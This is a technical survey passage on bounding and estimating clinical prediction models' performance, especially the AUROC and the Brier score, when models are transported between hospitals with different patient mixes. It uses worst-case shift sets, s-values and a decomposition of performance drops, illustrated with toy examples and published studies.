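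*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) relaxes the standard theory's assumption that both populations have the same variables and the same causal diagram. Hospitals often break this assumption, for example when one records a lactate level and another records only whether it was high. The paper's proposed generalisation relates models that describe the same system at different levels of detail.

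*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) shows how to combine partial information from several sources. In its example, observational data from one population and an experiment in another together determine the effect of an action in a third, although neither of the first two populations fully resembles the third. A hospital network might learn about testing from one site and about treatment from another.

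These bounds can eventually become unnecessary as the target hospital records outcomes for its own patients. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the same kind of two-variable diagram, in which each source shares a different mechanism with the target. Once the target has enough outcomes, its own data give a narrower range than the sources and the diagram do.

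## Why AUROC needs its own bounds

The methods so far mostly bound an average over patients, such as the Brier score or the share of wrong classifications. Studies of clinical models usually also report the AUROC, which is not an average over patients.

### A ratio over pairs of patients

Within each of the four toy risk groups, the AUROC is 0.5, because everyone in the group has the same prediction and every pair is a tie. Any weighted average of these values is 0.5, but the AUROC for the whole hospital is 0.80 because it also compares patients in different groups.

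Give each source patient a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> that states how much more common such patients are at the target. The AUROC there is then

$$\text{AUROC}(w)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}w_i\,w_j\,k_{ij}}{\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}w_i\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}w_j},$$

where *k*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if patient *i* has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. An average loss has one weight in each term. Here each term has two, and the denominator depends on the weights too.

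Errors in the weights therefore compound. If both patients in a pair have weights that are 20% too high relative to everyone else's, the pair's weight is 44% too high. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that such reweighted estimates can perform poorly when the weight model is not well estimated.

The search for a worst case also becomes harder. For an average loss, the adversary ranks patients by conditional loss and selects those with the highest. For the AUROC, a patient's effect depends on who else is selected. Suppose the adversary selects half of the toy source population by risk group. The lower two groups have an AUROC of 0.59, the middle two 0.66 and the upper two 0.65. Each of these selections is a local minimum, meaning that replacing a few patients with patients from any other group raises the AUROC. A search that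 moves in small steps could stop at 0.65 and miss 0.59. An analyst can check every combination of four groups, but not of thousands of covariate patterns.

The half with the worst AUROC has a Brier score of 0.069, the best of any half. Its patients all have low risks, so their outcomes are easy to predict but the patients are hard to rank. Finding the worst subpopulation for one measure therefore doesn't identify the worst for the other. If the adversary may select only a quarter of patients, it can choose a single risk group and get an AUROC of 0.5. It could lower a much better model's AUROC in the same way by choosing patients who all have similar scores.

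Fixing the outcome frequency makes the denominator constant. This helps most when the adversary can select on outcomes as well as covariates. It must then take the same share of the patients with the outcome as of those without it, and it lowers AUROC most by taking the lowest-scoring patients with the outcome and the highest-scoring patients without it. Neither choice affects the other, so sorting each group by score is enough to find both. When the adversary selects half of the toy population, the AUROC is 0.43, worse than chance.

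If the adversary can select only on covariates, each covariate pattern it selects includes patients with and without the outcome. AUROC's numerator still contains products of weights, so the search can have several local minima. With the outcome frequency fixed at 26.25%, the model's AUROC in the worst half of the toy population is 0.71.

### When the AUROC changes between hospitals

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that how a new patient mix changes a model's performance depends on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects. He defines a case-mix shift as a change in how common the causes are, while the way they produce their effects stays the same.

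Prognostic models usually predict outcomes from their causes. Age and diabetes, for example, help cause later heart disease. If a diabetes clinic differs from a general practice only by covariate shift, the model stays calibrated (its predicted risks match the observed outcome rates), but its AUROC can change.

In diagnosis, the outcome usually causes the features. A stroke causes the abnormalities on a brain scan, and strokes are more common among patients at a specialist stroke centre than at an ordinary hospital. If stroke patients' scans look alike at both hospitals, and so do other patients' scans, the difference between the hospitals is called label shift. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC stay the same because they depend only on how scores are distributed within each outcome class, but a model calibrated at one hospital is no longer calibrated at the other.

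Features and outcome can also be confounded, meaning they share a cause, as when smoking leads to both yellow fingers and lung cancer. If smoking becomes more common, calibration and the AUROC can both change.

For a model that predicts every risk exactly, the AUROC depends on only two features of the patient mix:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{\Delta}{4\,\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where μ is the average risk and Δ is the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen patients. In the toy example μ is 0.2625 and Δ is 0.231, which gives 0.80. If the target's patients are split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across the groups, the AUROC falls to 0.76 although every prediction is still right. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* accordingly suggests treating the AUROC as a measure of how widely risks are spread when comparing risk models.

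Van Amsterdam simulated a diagnostic and a prognostic model in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. His simulation parameters imply an AUROC of 0.76 for the diagnostic model in all three places, but 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital for the prognostic model. The average risk is one third in both general practice and hospital, so the prognostic model's AUROC is lower in hospital only because the patients' risks there are more alike.

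He also tested the account on 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. For each validation, he divided the change in AUROC by how far the original AUROC was above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as 20%. These changes varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as he predicted, with a variance about 8.2 times as large (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). However, only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic. The review had no numerical data on calibration, so he could not test his prediction about it.

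Simulations of cognitive impairment in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* give some supporting evidence on calibration. Van Amsterdam reports that models that used only causes of the outcome stayed calibrated when those causes shifted, while models that used effects of the outcome did not.

Few clinical models fit either type neatly. A sepsis model may use age, which affects the risk of sepsis, and lactate, which sepsis raises. Van Amsterdam acknowledges this problem, and also acknowledges that sensitivity and specificity vary with disease frequency in reviews of diagnostic studies. They would not vary if only disease frequency changed. A hospital should therefore be wary of assuming that a diagnostic model will keep its AUROC.

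His account changes how to read earlier validations. If both the AUROC and calibration were stable across several hospitals, those hospitals may have had similar patients. If one was stable and the other changed in the expected way, the patients differed, and the stability of the first measure is better evidence of robustness.

### Estimating the AUROC at the target

Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, give three estimators that need covariates but no outcomes from the target. All three assume transportability and overlap. The simplest uses the outcome probabilities *g*(*x*) estimated at the source:

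$$\widehat{\text{AUROC}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\hat g(x_i)\,\{1-\hat g(x_j)\}\,k_{ij}}{\sum_{i\ne j}\hat g(x_i)\,\{1-\hat g(x_j)\}},$$

where both sums cover ordered pairs of target patients. Each pair counts in proportion to the probability that patient *i* has the outcome and patient *j* does not. (The original formula gives no credit for ties, whereas *k*<sub>ij</sub> gives half.)

The weighting estimator applies the reweighting formula to pairs of source patients, with the same odds weights as for an average loss. The doubly robust estimator adds the two contributions and subtracts what the outcome model predicts for the weighted source pairs. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* proves that double robustness also holds in an extension to several source studies.

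A hospital may have only summary statistics for its patients. *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2025) weights the source patients to match such statistics, and extends this method to pairs of patients. The paper applies the method to stair-climbing power as a predictor of six-month survival in advanced lung cancer.

To relax transportability, the analyst can replace *g*(*x*) with the tilted probability *m*<sub>η</sub>(*x*):

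$$\text{AUROC}(\eta)=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}m_\eta(x_i)\,\{1-m_\eta(x_j)\}\,k_{ij}}{\sum_{i\ne j}m_\eta(x_i)\,\{1-m_\eta(x_j)\}}.$$

Neither Steingrimsson and colleagues nor *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* applies the tilt to the AUROC, but the substitution is valid because the formula needs only the outcome probabilities at the target, whatever their source. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) takes a similar step in a related tilt model. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate how scores are distributed among target patients with and without the outcome, then calculates a single AUROC estimate, rather than a range, from those two distributions.

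Missing outcomes cause the same difficulty within one dataset. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) treats each missing outcome as a random variable and derives the mean and covariance of the resulting ratio. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) compares four methods of estimating a cognitive test's AUROC on Alzheimer's data in which some patients' disease status is unknown. The estimates range from 0.584 to 0.791. The paper's own method gives the highest, with a 95% interval of 0.779 to 0.803, so the choice of assumptions matters far more here than sampling error. Inverse probability weighting gives 0.744, with an interval from −1.289 to 2.778, which extends well outside the possible AUROC range of 0 to 1.

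### Why a uniform tilt gives false comfort

In the toy example, the AUROC can be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.88 if each group's odds of the outcome can move separately between half and double their original values. Changing all the odds together makes the model appear barely affected by changes in outcome rates, because halving them all gives an AUROC of 0.794 and doubling them all gives 0.800.

| Largest change in the odds | AUROC, same factor for all groups | AUROC, separate factors |
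|---|---|---|
| None | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| 1.5 times up or down | 0.796 to 0.800 | 0.737 to 0.851 |
| 2 times up or down | 0.794 to 0.800 | 0.681 to 0.882 |
| 4 times up or down | 0.789 to 0.800 | 0.516 to 0.935 |
| No limit | 0.749 to 0.800 | 0 to 1 |

The middle column is narrow because a uniform tilt has little effect on ranking. It changes the general level of risk, but not which group has the higher risk or the odds ratio between any two groups. Under label shift, where the patient mix also changes, the AUROC would not change. This stability therefore results from the kinds of shift the set allows and is not evidence of how well the model ranks patients at the target.

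The earlier toy target with an outcome rate of 0.30 in the 0.10 group has an AUROC of 0.74. No uniform tilt gives an AUROC that low. An analyst who fitted the tilt to this hospital's outcome frequency would report an AUROC of 0.80.

The wider range is easy to calculate when the target's patient mix is known. Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the share of target patients with a lower score than patient *i*, plus half the share with the same score. Now compare a random patient with the outcome to a random patient from the whole hospital. With probability π, the outcome frequency, the other patient has the outcome too, and each is equally likely to have the higher score. Otherwise the chance of a correct ranking is the AUROC. The average of *r* among patients with the outcome is therefore π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC, which rearranges to

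$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i m_i r_i-\frac12\pi^2}{\pi(1-\pi)},\qquad \pi=\frac1n\sum_i m_i,$$

where *m*<sub>i</sub> is the patient's outcome probability. If π is fixed, this is linear in the outcome probabilities. To find the worst case, the analyst starts with every probability at its lower limit and raises them to their upper limits in order of score, lowest first, until the outcome frequency reaches π. At most one score group ends up between its limits. If π is unknown, the analyst repeats this for each possible value and takes the lowest AUROC.

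In the toy hospital with the worst AUROC, the odds are doubled in the lower two groups and halved in the upper two. The outcome rates are then 9.5%, 18.2%, 17.6% and 42.9%, so the model ranks the middle two groups in the wrong order. In the hospital with the worst Brier score, the odds in the 0.30 group are doubled instead of halved. The hospital with the worst AUROC has a Brier score of 0.170, and the one with the worst Brier score, 0.198, has an AUROC of 0.694. Reporting the two worst values as one hospital's performance would be wrong because no hospital in this example can have both.

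Knowing the outcome frequency hardly narrows the range of possible AUROCs. If the frequency is 26.25%, as at the source, and each group's odds can still halve or double, the AUROC is between 0.69 and 0.88. A uniform tilt with the same information would give exactly 0.80. In practice, the source outcome rates are estimates, so the analyst would have to widen either result to allow for sampling error.

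### Training for the worst AUROC

Published work on worst-case AUROC is mainly about training a model to perform as well as possible in the worst case, whereas a hospital needs to know how badly a given model could perform. An approximation that helps with training can be far too loose to use as a bound.

*A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model* (Ma and Lejeune, 2020) treats each pair of patients with opposite outcomes as one data point. Its shift set contains every distribution of pairs within a chosen distance of the observed one, where distance is the average amount pairs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The resulting problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. But the set includes distributions that give a pair extra weight without giving extra weight to the same patients in other pairs. No change in patient mix could produce such a distribution,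 so the worst case may not correspond to any hospital.

They also replace the AUROC with a hinge loss, which is zero only if the patient with the outcome scores at least 1 point higher than the patient without it, and which grows steadily as that gap shrinks or reverses. The average hinge loss is at least the share of pairs ranked wrongly, so one minus the loss is a lower limit on the AUROC. For the toy model at the source, where there is no shift and the true AUROC is 0.80, this limit is 0.24. Rescaling the predictions can raise it to at most 0.54.

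The looseness matters less in training, where the loss only has to lead to a good model. In Ma and Lejeune's tests with small training sets, their models generally did better than support vector machines and models trained with ordinary AUROC methods. On most datasets, they also had better worst-case results on new data.

In *DRAUC*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead let the adversary change individual patients' features, subject to a limit on the average squared change. With their squared-error substitute for the AUROC, the exact training problem alternates between minimising and maximising four times, and they know of no algorithm to solve it. They therefore minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

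When outcomes are rare, a small average change in scores can ruin an AUROC. Suppose one patient has the outcome and a score of 0.99, and 99 patients do not and have scores of 0.01. The AUROC is 1. If every score moves to about 0.02, the model can no longer rank the patients, and a tiny further change can put the patient with the outcome below all the others, which brings the AUROC to 0. The average squared change is only about 0.01, because almost all of it falls on one patient.

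Dai and colleagues address this by setting separate limits for patients with and without the outcome. If the two limits are equal, the adversary in this example needs an average squared change of about 0.24 in each class. They tested the method on deliberately corrupted benchmark datasets, not patient records.

Neither paper calculates the lowest AUROC a fixed model could have at a hospital with no outcome data, and there appears to be no published method for doing so. The rank calculation solves part of this problem when the patient mix is known and the analyst can put limits on the outcome odds. When the patient mix is unknown, local minima remain a problem, and a search that stops early will overestimate the lowest AUROC.

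### What a stable AUROC can hide

Even a correct and narrow range for the AUROC would leave out much of what a hospital needs to know. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. But a hospital must choose an alarm threshold in advance, and such a transformation can make that threshold useless.

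Suppose the toy model raises an alarm when the predicted risk is above 0.50. At the source, the alarm flags the top group and catches 57% of patients with the outcome. The target records one input differently, which halves the odds the model predicts for everyone, while the true risks stay the same. The top group's prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.43, so the model never raises an alarm, but the AUROC is still 0.80. The Brier score also changes little, rising from 0.147 to 0.159.

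A change in patient mix can have a similar effect. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* evaluates a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The source data come from two screening trials, and the target is the US population eligible for one of them, represented by 219 survey participants. These participants had more illness than the trial patients. For example, 28% had a history of heart disease or heart attack, compared with 12% to 13% in the trials. The same threshold applies to both populations:

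| Measure | Source trials | Target, doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.700 | 0.689 |
| Sensitivity | 0.613 | 0.841 |
| Specificity | 0.673 | 0.408 |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.082 |

The AUROC barely changes, but the share of people without cancer whom the model flags rises from 33% to 59%. A screening service that used the source figures to plan its scans would have far too little capacity. The target figures assume transportability, and they could not be checked because the survey participants' outcomes were unavailable.

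Roberts and colleagues suggest reporting how much sensitivity and specificity change between datasets, averaged over all thresholds. This requires outcomes from both datasets, so the target hospital cannot do it yet. But it can run the model on its own patients and count how many the model flags. In the toy example, the share of patients flagged would fall from 25% to zero, and the hospital would notice this before recording any outcomes.

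## How large a shift to allow

A count of flagged patients can show that the target hospital differs from the source, but not how large a difference the worst case should allow for, and every bound depends on that choice. In the toy example, raising the limit on separate changes in the odds from 1.5 to 4 raises the worst-case Brier score from 0.175 to 0.266, and the source data provide no reason to prefer either limit.

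### Limiting the distance between two populations

The limits so far apply to particular quantities, such as the odds of the outcome or of a test. Much of the optimization literature instead limits the overall distance between the source and target populations. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_z Q(z)\log\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)},$$

where *P*(*z*) is the share of source patients of kind *z* and *Q*(*z*) is their share at the target. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two populations are identical, and infinite if the target has any kind of patient who never appears at the source. The earlier toy target whose groups make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its patients is 0.106 nats from the source.

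A KL ball is the shift set of all populations within a chosen divergence ρ of the source. A dual formula again reduces the search to a single number:

$$\max_{D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\min_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[e^{L/\lambda}\big]\right\}.$$

The worst population in the ball gives a patient with loss *L* a weight proportional to e<sup>*L*/λ</sup>, so the weight rises smoothly with the loss. Under a subpopulation limit, the worst population instead contains only patients whose losses are at or above a cut-off. If the weights may depend only on covariates, the expected loss given the covariates replaces *L*.

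The 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% hospital has a Brier score of 0.182. The smallest ball that contains it gives a worst-case score of 0.183, and the smallest subpopulation shift set that contains it gives 0.198. The two bounds differ more for the toy target where the 0.10 group has an outcome rate of 0.30. That hospital has a true score of 0.187 and is 0.038 nats from the source, counting outcomes as well as covariates. The ball with that radius gives a bound of 0.208, and the subpopulation bound is 0.371.

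Compared with a subpopulation limit, a small KL ball leaves more room for rare kinds of patient to become more common and less room for common kinds to disappear. If a kind of patient rises from 1% to 3% of the population, the divergence is 0.013 nats, but a subpopulation limit permits this only if *a* is at most one third. If a kind of patient who makes up half the source disappears, the divergence is 0.69 nats, but a subpopulation limit permits this with *a* as high as one half.

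### Patients unlike any at the source

A KL ball cannot contain a hospital with a new kind of patient. A Wasserstein ball can, because it measures how far patients' values must move to turn one population into the other. Let *d*(*z′*, *z*) be the cost of changing a patient's values from *z* to *z′*, such as the squared change in a laboratory result. The Wasserstein distance *W* is the lowest average cost of turning the source population into the target, and the worst case is

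$$\max_{W(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\Big[\max_{z'}\big(L(z')-\gamma\,d(z',z)\big)\Big]\right\}.$$

For a given γ, each patient takes the values that maximize the loss minus γ times the size of the change. No source patient needs to have had those values.

Suppose a model flags patients with a lactate above 2 mmol/L and is wrong about 10% of patients. Another 10% are classified correctly, but a change of 0.2 mmol/L would make the model wrong about them too. Changing only these patients' values doubles the error rate, with an average squared change across all patients of 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. A laboratory might well know whether its analyser could be off by 0.2 mmol/L. But an analyser that reads high for everyone would correct some errors while causing others, whereas the worst-case shift includes only the harmful changes.

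The distance also depends on the units of each predictor. If the model includes age and lactate, the analyst must decide how many years of age count as the same size of change as 1 mmol/L of lactate. Many versions of the distance, including the one discussed below, also don't allow the outcome to change, so a 60-year-old who survived can become a 90-year-old who survived. This is a reasonable way to represent a recording error, but not a hospital with older patients, because older patients are usually more likely to die.

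### Finding the tipping point

An analyst can choose an unacceptable loss and calculate the smallest shift that produces it, instead of choosing the size of the shift and calculating the loss. This smallest shift is called the tipping point. The certificate of robustness is an example, with shifts measured by subpopulation size.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure the tipping point by KL divergence. Their s-value concerns any statistical quantity that could change sign, such as a treatment effect. For a prediction model, that quantity can be the expected loss minus the highest acceptable loss *r*, which gives

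$$s=\max_Q\; e^{-D(Q\|P)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[L]=r.$$

An s-value near 1 means that a very small shift would make the loss unacceptable. A value of 0 means that no reweighting of source patients could do so. As with the worst case, the search over populations reduces to one number:

$$s=\min_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[e^{\lambda(L-r)}\big].$$

If the losses have standard deviation σ and the average loss is close to *r*, then *s* is approximately exp(−(*r* − average loss)²/(2σ²)). The tipping point is therefore close when the margin, *r* − average loss, is small compared with σ.

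A variable-specific s-value allows only the distribution of chosen variables to shift. The formula then uses the conditional loss given those variables, which the analyst has to estimate. For the toy model and an acceptable Brier score of 0.20, the s-value is 0.79 if only the mix of risk groups can change, and 0.97 if outcome rates can change too. The table compares these with the tipping points for earlier shift sets:

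| What may change | Smallest shift that raises the Brier score to 0.20 |
|---|---|
| Outcome odds, same factor for all groups | 2.6 times the source's odds |
| Outcome odds, separate factors | Up to 2.04 times higher or lower |
| Patient mix, subpopulation limit | Worst 61% of source patients |
| Patient mix, KL divergence | 0.24 nats |
| Patient mix and outcomes, subpopulation limit | Worst 73% of source patients |
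| Patient mix and outcomes, KL divergence | 0.030 nats |

All six rows describe the same model and the same standard. The top row is probably the easiest to judge, because odds 2.6 times as high would mean an outcome frequency of 42% instead of 26%, and a clinician may know whether that is plausible. But this row also has the narrowest shift set, so a hospital could reach a Brier score of 0.20 at a much lower outcome frequency.

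Gupta and Rothenhäusler first illustrate the measure with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have almost the same regression line (slope 0.5, p-value 0.002). The s-values for the slope reaching zero are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0, so the first two slopes could fall to zero if the population changed, even though their p-values match those of the other two.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler also studied 722 participants in an American job programme, which raised earnings by an estimated $820 on average. A change in the distribution of age, education or previous earnings could reverse the sign of this effect. The estimate was $1,637 in one part of the data and −$848 in a second. They built a training set mostly from the second part, with 5% to 30% of the first part mixed in. When they reweighted this set to match the held-out participants' average age, education and previous earnings, the estimate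 came closer to the held-out one. A hospital could use variable-specific s-values in the same way, to decide which averages to collect from its own records before estimating a model's performance. None of the paper's main examples is clinical, however.

### Doubling an error rate

Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10% of source patients, and a hospital would reject it if the error rate reached 20%. The smallest shift that does this doubles the share of patients with errors and slightly reduces the share of everyone else. Its divergence is

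$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.9}=0.044\text{ nats}.$$

The s-value is e<sup>−0.044</sup>, or 0.96. If the analyst measures shifts by subpopulation size and lets selection depend on errors, the tipping point is 50%, because any half of the population that includes every error has an error rate of 20%.

Few clinicians could judge whether 0.044 nats is a large shift without a familiar comparison. It is about the divergence between a hospital where 50% of patients are women and one where 65% are, or between two hospitals whose average ages differ by 4.5 years, if age is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years. These comparisons can make the classifier seem too fragile, because hospitals often differ this much, but neither difference would double the error rate unless it was closely related to the errors. The tipping point is the smallest shift that could double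 the error rate, and most shifts of that size would increase it much less.

Small differences also add up across variables. If two hospitals differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 20 independent, normally distributed laboratory values, the divergence is 0.10 nats. A radius set to the total measured divergence between two hospitals would therefore grow with the number of variables they recorded, even if the extra variables had nothing to do with the model's errors.

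The 50% figure is misleading in the opposite direction. It describes the same shift as the other scale but makes the classifier look safe instead of fragile. A clinician may find it absurd that a hospital would treat only half of the source's patients and still include every one the model got wrong. But the error rate could also reach 20% without any such selection, for example if the hospital defined the outcome differently.

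Gupta and Rothenhäusler say the threshold should depend on the shift expected between settings, but suggest from experience treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. For a classifier with an error rate of 10%, an s-value of 0.6 corresponds exactly to an error rate of 50%, so the rule would flag the classifier as unstable for any maximum acceptable error rate between 10% and 50%. The threshold may be useful for regression coefficients, but it is much too strict for this purpose.

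### Reweighting patients and altering their records

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine the two kinds of shift. In their measure, an adversary may change how common each patient is and also alter the patient's recorded values. The stability of a model is the lowest cost of raising its loss to *r*:

$$\mathcal{R}(r)=\min\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\theta_1\,w\,d(z',z)+\theta_2\,(w\log w-w+1)\big],$$

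subject to an average weight *w* of 1 and an average of *w* × *L*(*z′*) of at least *r*. The parameter θ<sub>1</sub> sets the price of altering records and θ<sub>2</sub> the price of reweighting. A higher 𝓡 means a more stable model. The dual is

$$\mathcal{R}(r)=\max_{h\ge0}\left\{hr-\theta_2\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[e^{\ell_h(z)/\theta_2}\big]\right\},\qquad \ell_h(z)=\max_{z'}\big\{h\,L(z')-\theta_1\,d(z',z)\big\}.$$

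If θ<sub>1</sub> is infinite, no patient's record can change, and 𝓡 is θ<sub>2</sub> times the divergence at the tipping point. Doubling an error rate of 10% takes a divergence of 0.044, so 𝓡 is 0.009 when θ<sub>2</sub> = 0.2. A value of 𝓡 is therefore meaningless without θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, though 𝓡 can still rank models when both are the same for every model.

In a simulated example with two classes of 100 points each, reweighting alone put most of the weight on a few points near the decision boundary. Changing only the values moved many points a long way. Allowing both gave moderate changes spread over more points, which Blanchet and colleagues consider more realistic.

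They then compared three ways of training neural networks, using data on income, on health insurance, and on deaths among 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients. Adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered inputs, gave the most stable models when the penalty for altering records was small. Tilted training, which emphasises cases with high losses, did better when the penalty for reweighting was small. Both gave more stable models than ordinary training on the income task. The relative size of the two penalties can therefore determine which model looks best, so a hospital would need to know whether it was more worried about different patients or different records.

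The measure can also restrict changes to a single variable. A logistic model and a neural network that predicted COVID-19 deaths were both sensitive to changes in age. The logistic model was very accurate for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, but had low F1 scores in both groups, apparently because it predicted survival for most of the young and death for most of the old. Training a separate model for each age group raised those scores substantially. A model can be sensitive to age without being faulty, since age strongly affects the risk of dying from COVID-19, but here the sensitivity led the researchers to a weakness in the model.

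Blanchet and colleagues tested the COVID-19 models on the other half of the same dataset. The experiments therefore show that the measure responds to different kinds of training as intended, but they don't show that models with a higher 𝓡 perform better at other hospitals.

### Using differences between past hospitals

If outcomes are available from several other hospitals, the analyst can calculate how large a limit on the shift would have been needed for the bound to hold at those hospitals. The hospital can then avoid judging directly what limit in nats or what subpopulation size is reasonable.

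One way to choose the limit on the shift is to leave out one hospital at a time. The analyst evaluates the model at the others, calculates bounds for the omitted hospital as if its outcomes were missing, and finds the smallest limit whose bound covers the model's actual performance there. After doing this for each hospital, the analyst can use the largest of these limits for the new hospital. If the new hospital is like a random draw from the same pool, the chance that it needs a larger limit than any of *K* earlier hospitals is 1/(*K* + 1). With the four health systems that tested the Epic sepsis model, this chance would be 20%, and reducing it to 5% would take 19 hospitals.

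The limit is large enough if the worst-case performance it allows is at least as bad as the omitted hospital's. This limit can be smaller than one that allows the hospital's actual shift. In the toy target where one group's outcome rate is 0.30 instead of 0.10, that group's odds are 3.9 times the source's. Yet a limit of 1.75 on separate changes gives a worst-case Brier score of 0.187, equal to the target's, and a limit of 1.5 is enough to reach its AUROC of 0.74. A limit calibrated for one measure may therefore be too small or too large for another.

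A target hospital can also set limits from known practice rates, such as how often it tests lactate, just as it can use a rough outcome frequency to set η in a uniform tilt. In the sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues, the difference in lactate testing between the two hospitals was 0.058 nats, more than the smallest shift that could double an error rate of 10%. Yet the model's accuracy fell only slightly, which is further evidence that ordinary differences do much less harm than the worst difference of the same size. A practice rate limits only differences in the practice it measures, so the lactate testing rate doesn't limit differences in how the hospitals define sepsis.

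### How much AUROC has varied

The most direct evidence for how large a shift to allow is how much the performance of existing models varies between sites. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 models for cardiovascular disease. After accounting for sampling error, they estimated the standard deviation of each model's AUROC between settings. This averaged 0.055 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

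If a model's AUROC has a between-site standard deviation of 0.05, a 95% prediction interval for a new site extends at least about 0.10 in each direction. More validations give a better estimate of the average, but they can't narrow the interval beyond that because they don't reduce the variation between hospitals. A model with an average AUROC of 0.80 could therefore have an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.90 at the next hospital.

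Most models have too few validations (the median was two) to estimate separately how much each one's performance varies between sites. With fewer than five validations, the usual meta-analysis methods greatly underestimated the uncertainty about performance at a new site. Van Leeuwen and colleagues instead used the variation across all the models as a starting point for each one, and the resulting intervals contained new results about as often as intended.

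An analyst can convert such an interval into a shift set. If the toy target has the same patient mix as the source, letting each group's odds change by a factor of up to about 1.8 gives a lowest AUROC of 0.70. This limit would roughly reproduce the variation among published validations. It is only a rough guide because the models all concerned cardiovascular disease, and because some of the variation came from differences in patient mix, which an analyst could see in the toy target's own records. A 95% prediction interval should also miss about one new site in 20, so its lower end is a plausible bad result rather than a worst case.

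### How much of a past drop came from covariates

If earlier falls in performance came mostly from differences in patient mix, a hospital could correct for patient mix using its own covariate records and allow only a small extra shift in outcome rates. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for checking whether they did. The method needs outcome data from both hospitals being compared, so a target hospital cannot use it for itself, but it can be applied to pairs of hospitals that already have these data.

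The method compares the conditional losses of the two populations on the patients they have in common. Let ℓ<sub>P</sub>(*x*) and ℓ<sub>Q</sub>(*x*) be the conditional losses at the source and target, and let *S* be a shared population in which a covariate pattern is common only if it is common in both. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]={}&\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]\big)\\
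&+\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q-\ell_P]\\
&+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the effect of moving from the source's patient mix to the shared one, the middle line is the effect of a changed relation between covariates and outcomes, and the bottom line is the effect of moving from the shared mix to the target's. Cai and colleagues define the shared mix *S* by making the share of each covariate pattern *x* proportional to *P*(*x*)*Q*(*x*)/(*P*(*x*) + *Q*(*x*)). To estimate the terms, they train a classifier to tell source patients from target patients, then give more weight to patients whose origin is hard to guess.

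Suppose a toy target has both earlier differences: a patient mix of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and an outcome rate of 0.30 in the 0.10 group. Its Brier score is 0.214, which is 0.067 higher than at the source. The three terms are 0.020, 0.038 and 0.009, so patient mix accounts for 44% of the rise and outcome rates for 56%.

In their main example, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people were employed, and tested it in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The two covariate terms accounted for 0.78 and 1.35 percentage points, each with a standard error of about 0.7, which together made up only about a quarter of the drop. The changed relation between covariates and employment accounted for 6.29 points.

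The researchers deliberately produced this result by leaving education out of the data. Marylanders are more educated on average, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded covariates had different chances of having a job. Retraining the model with education included raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. Nearly all of the resulting 17-point drop came from people unlike those in the training data.

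How large a shift to allow also depends on how the model represents its inputs. For satellite images, an ordinary network lost about 7.4 points of accuracy on later images, all because of shifts in the features it had learned. Domain-adversarial training, which makes two populations look similar to the network, reduced this loss to 1.7 points, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels rose from zero to 5.3 points. Most of the loss after this training therefore came from a change that covariate records could not reveal.

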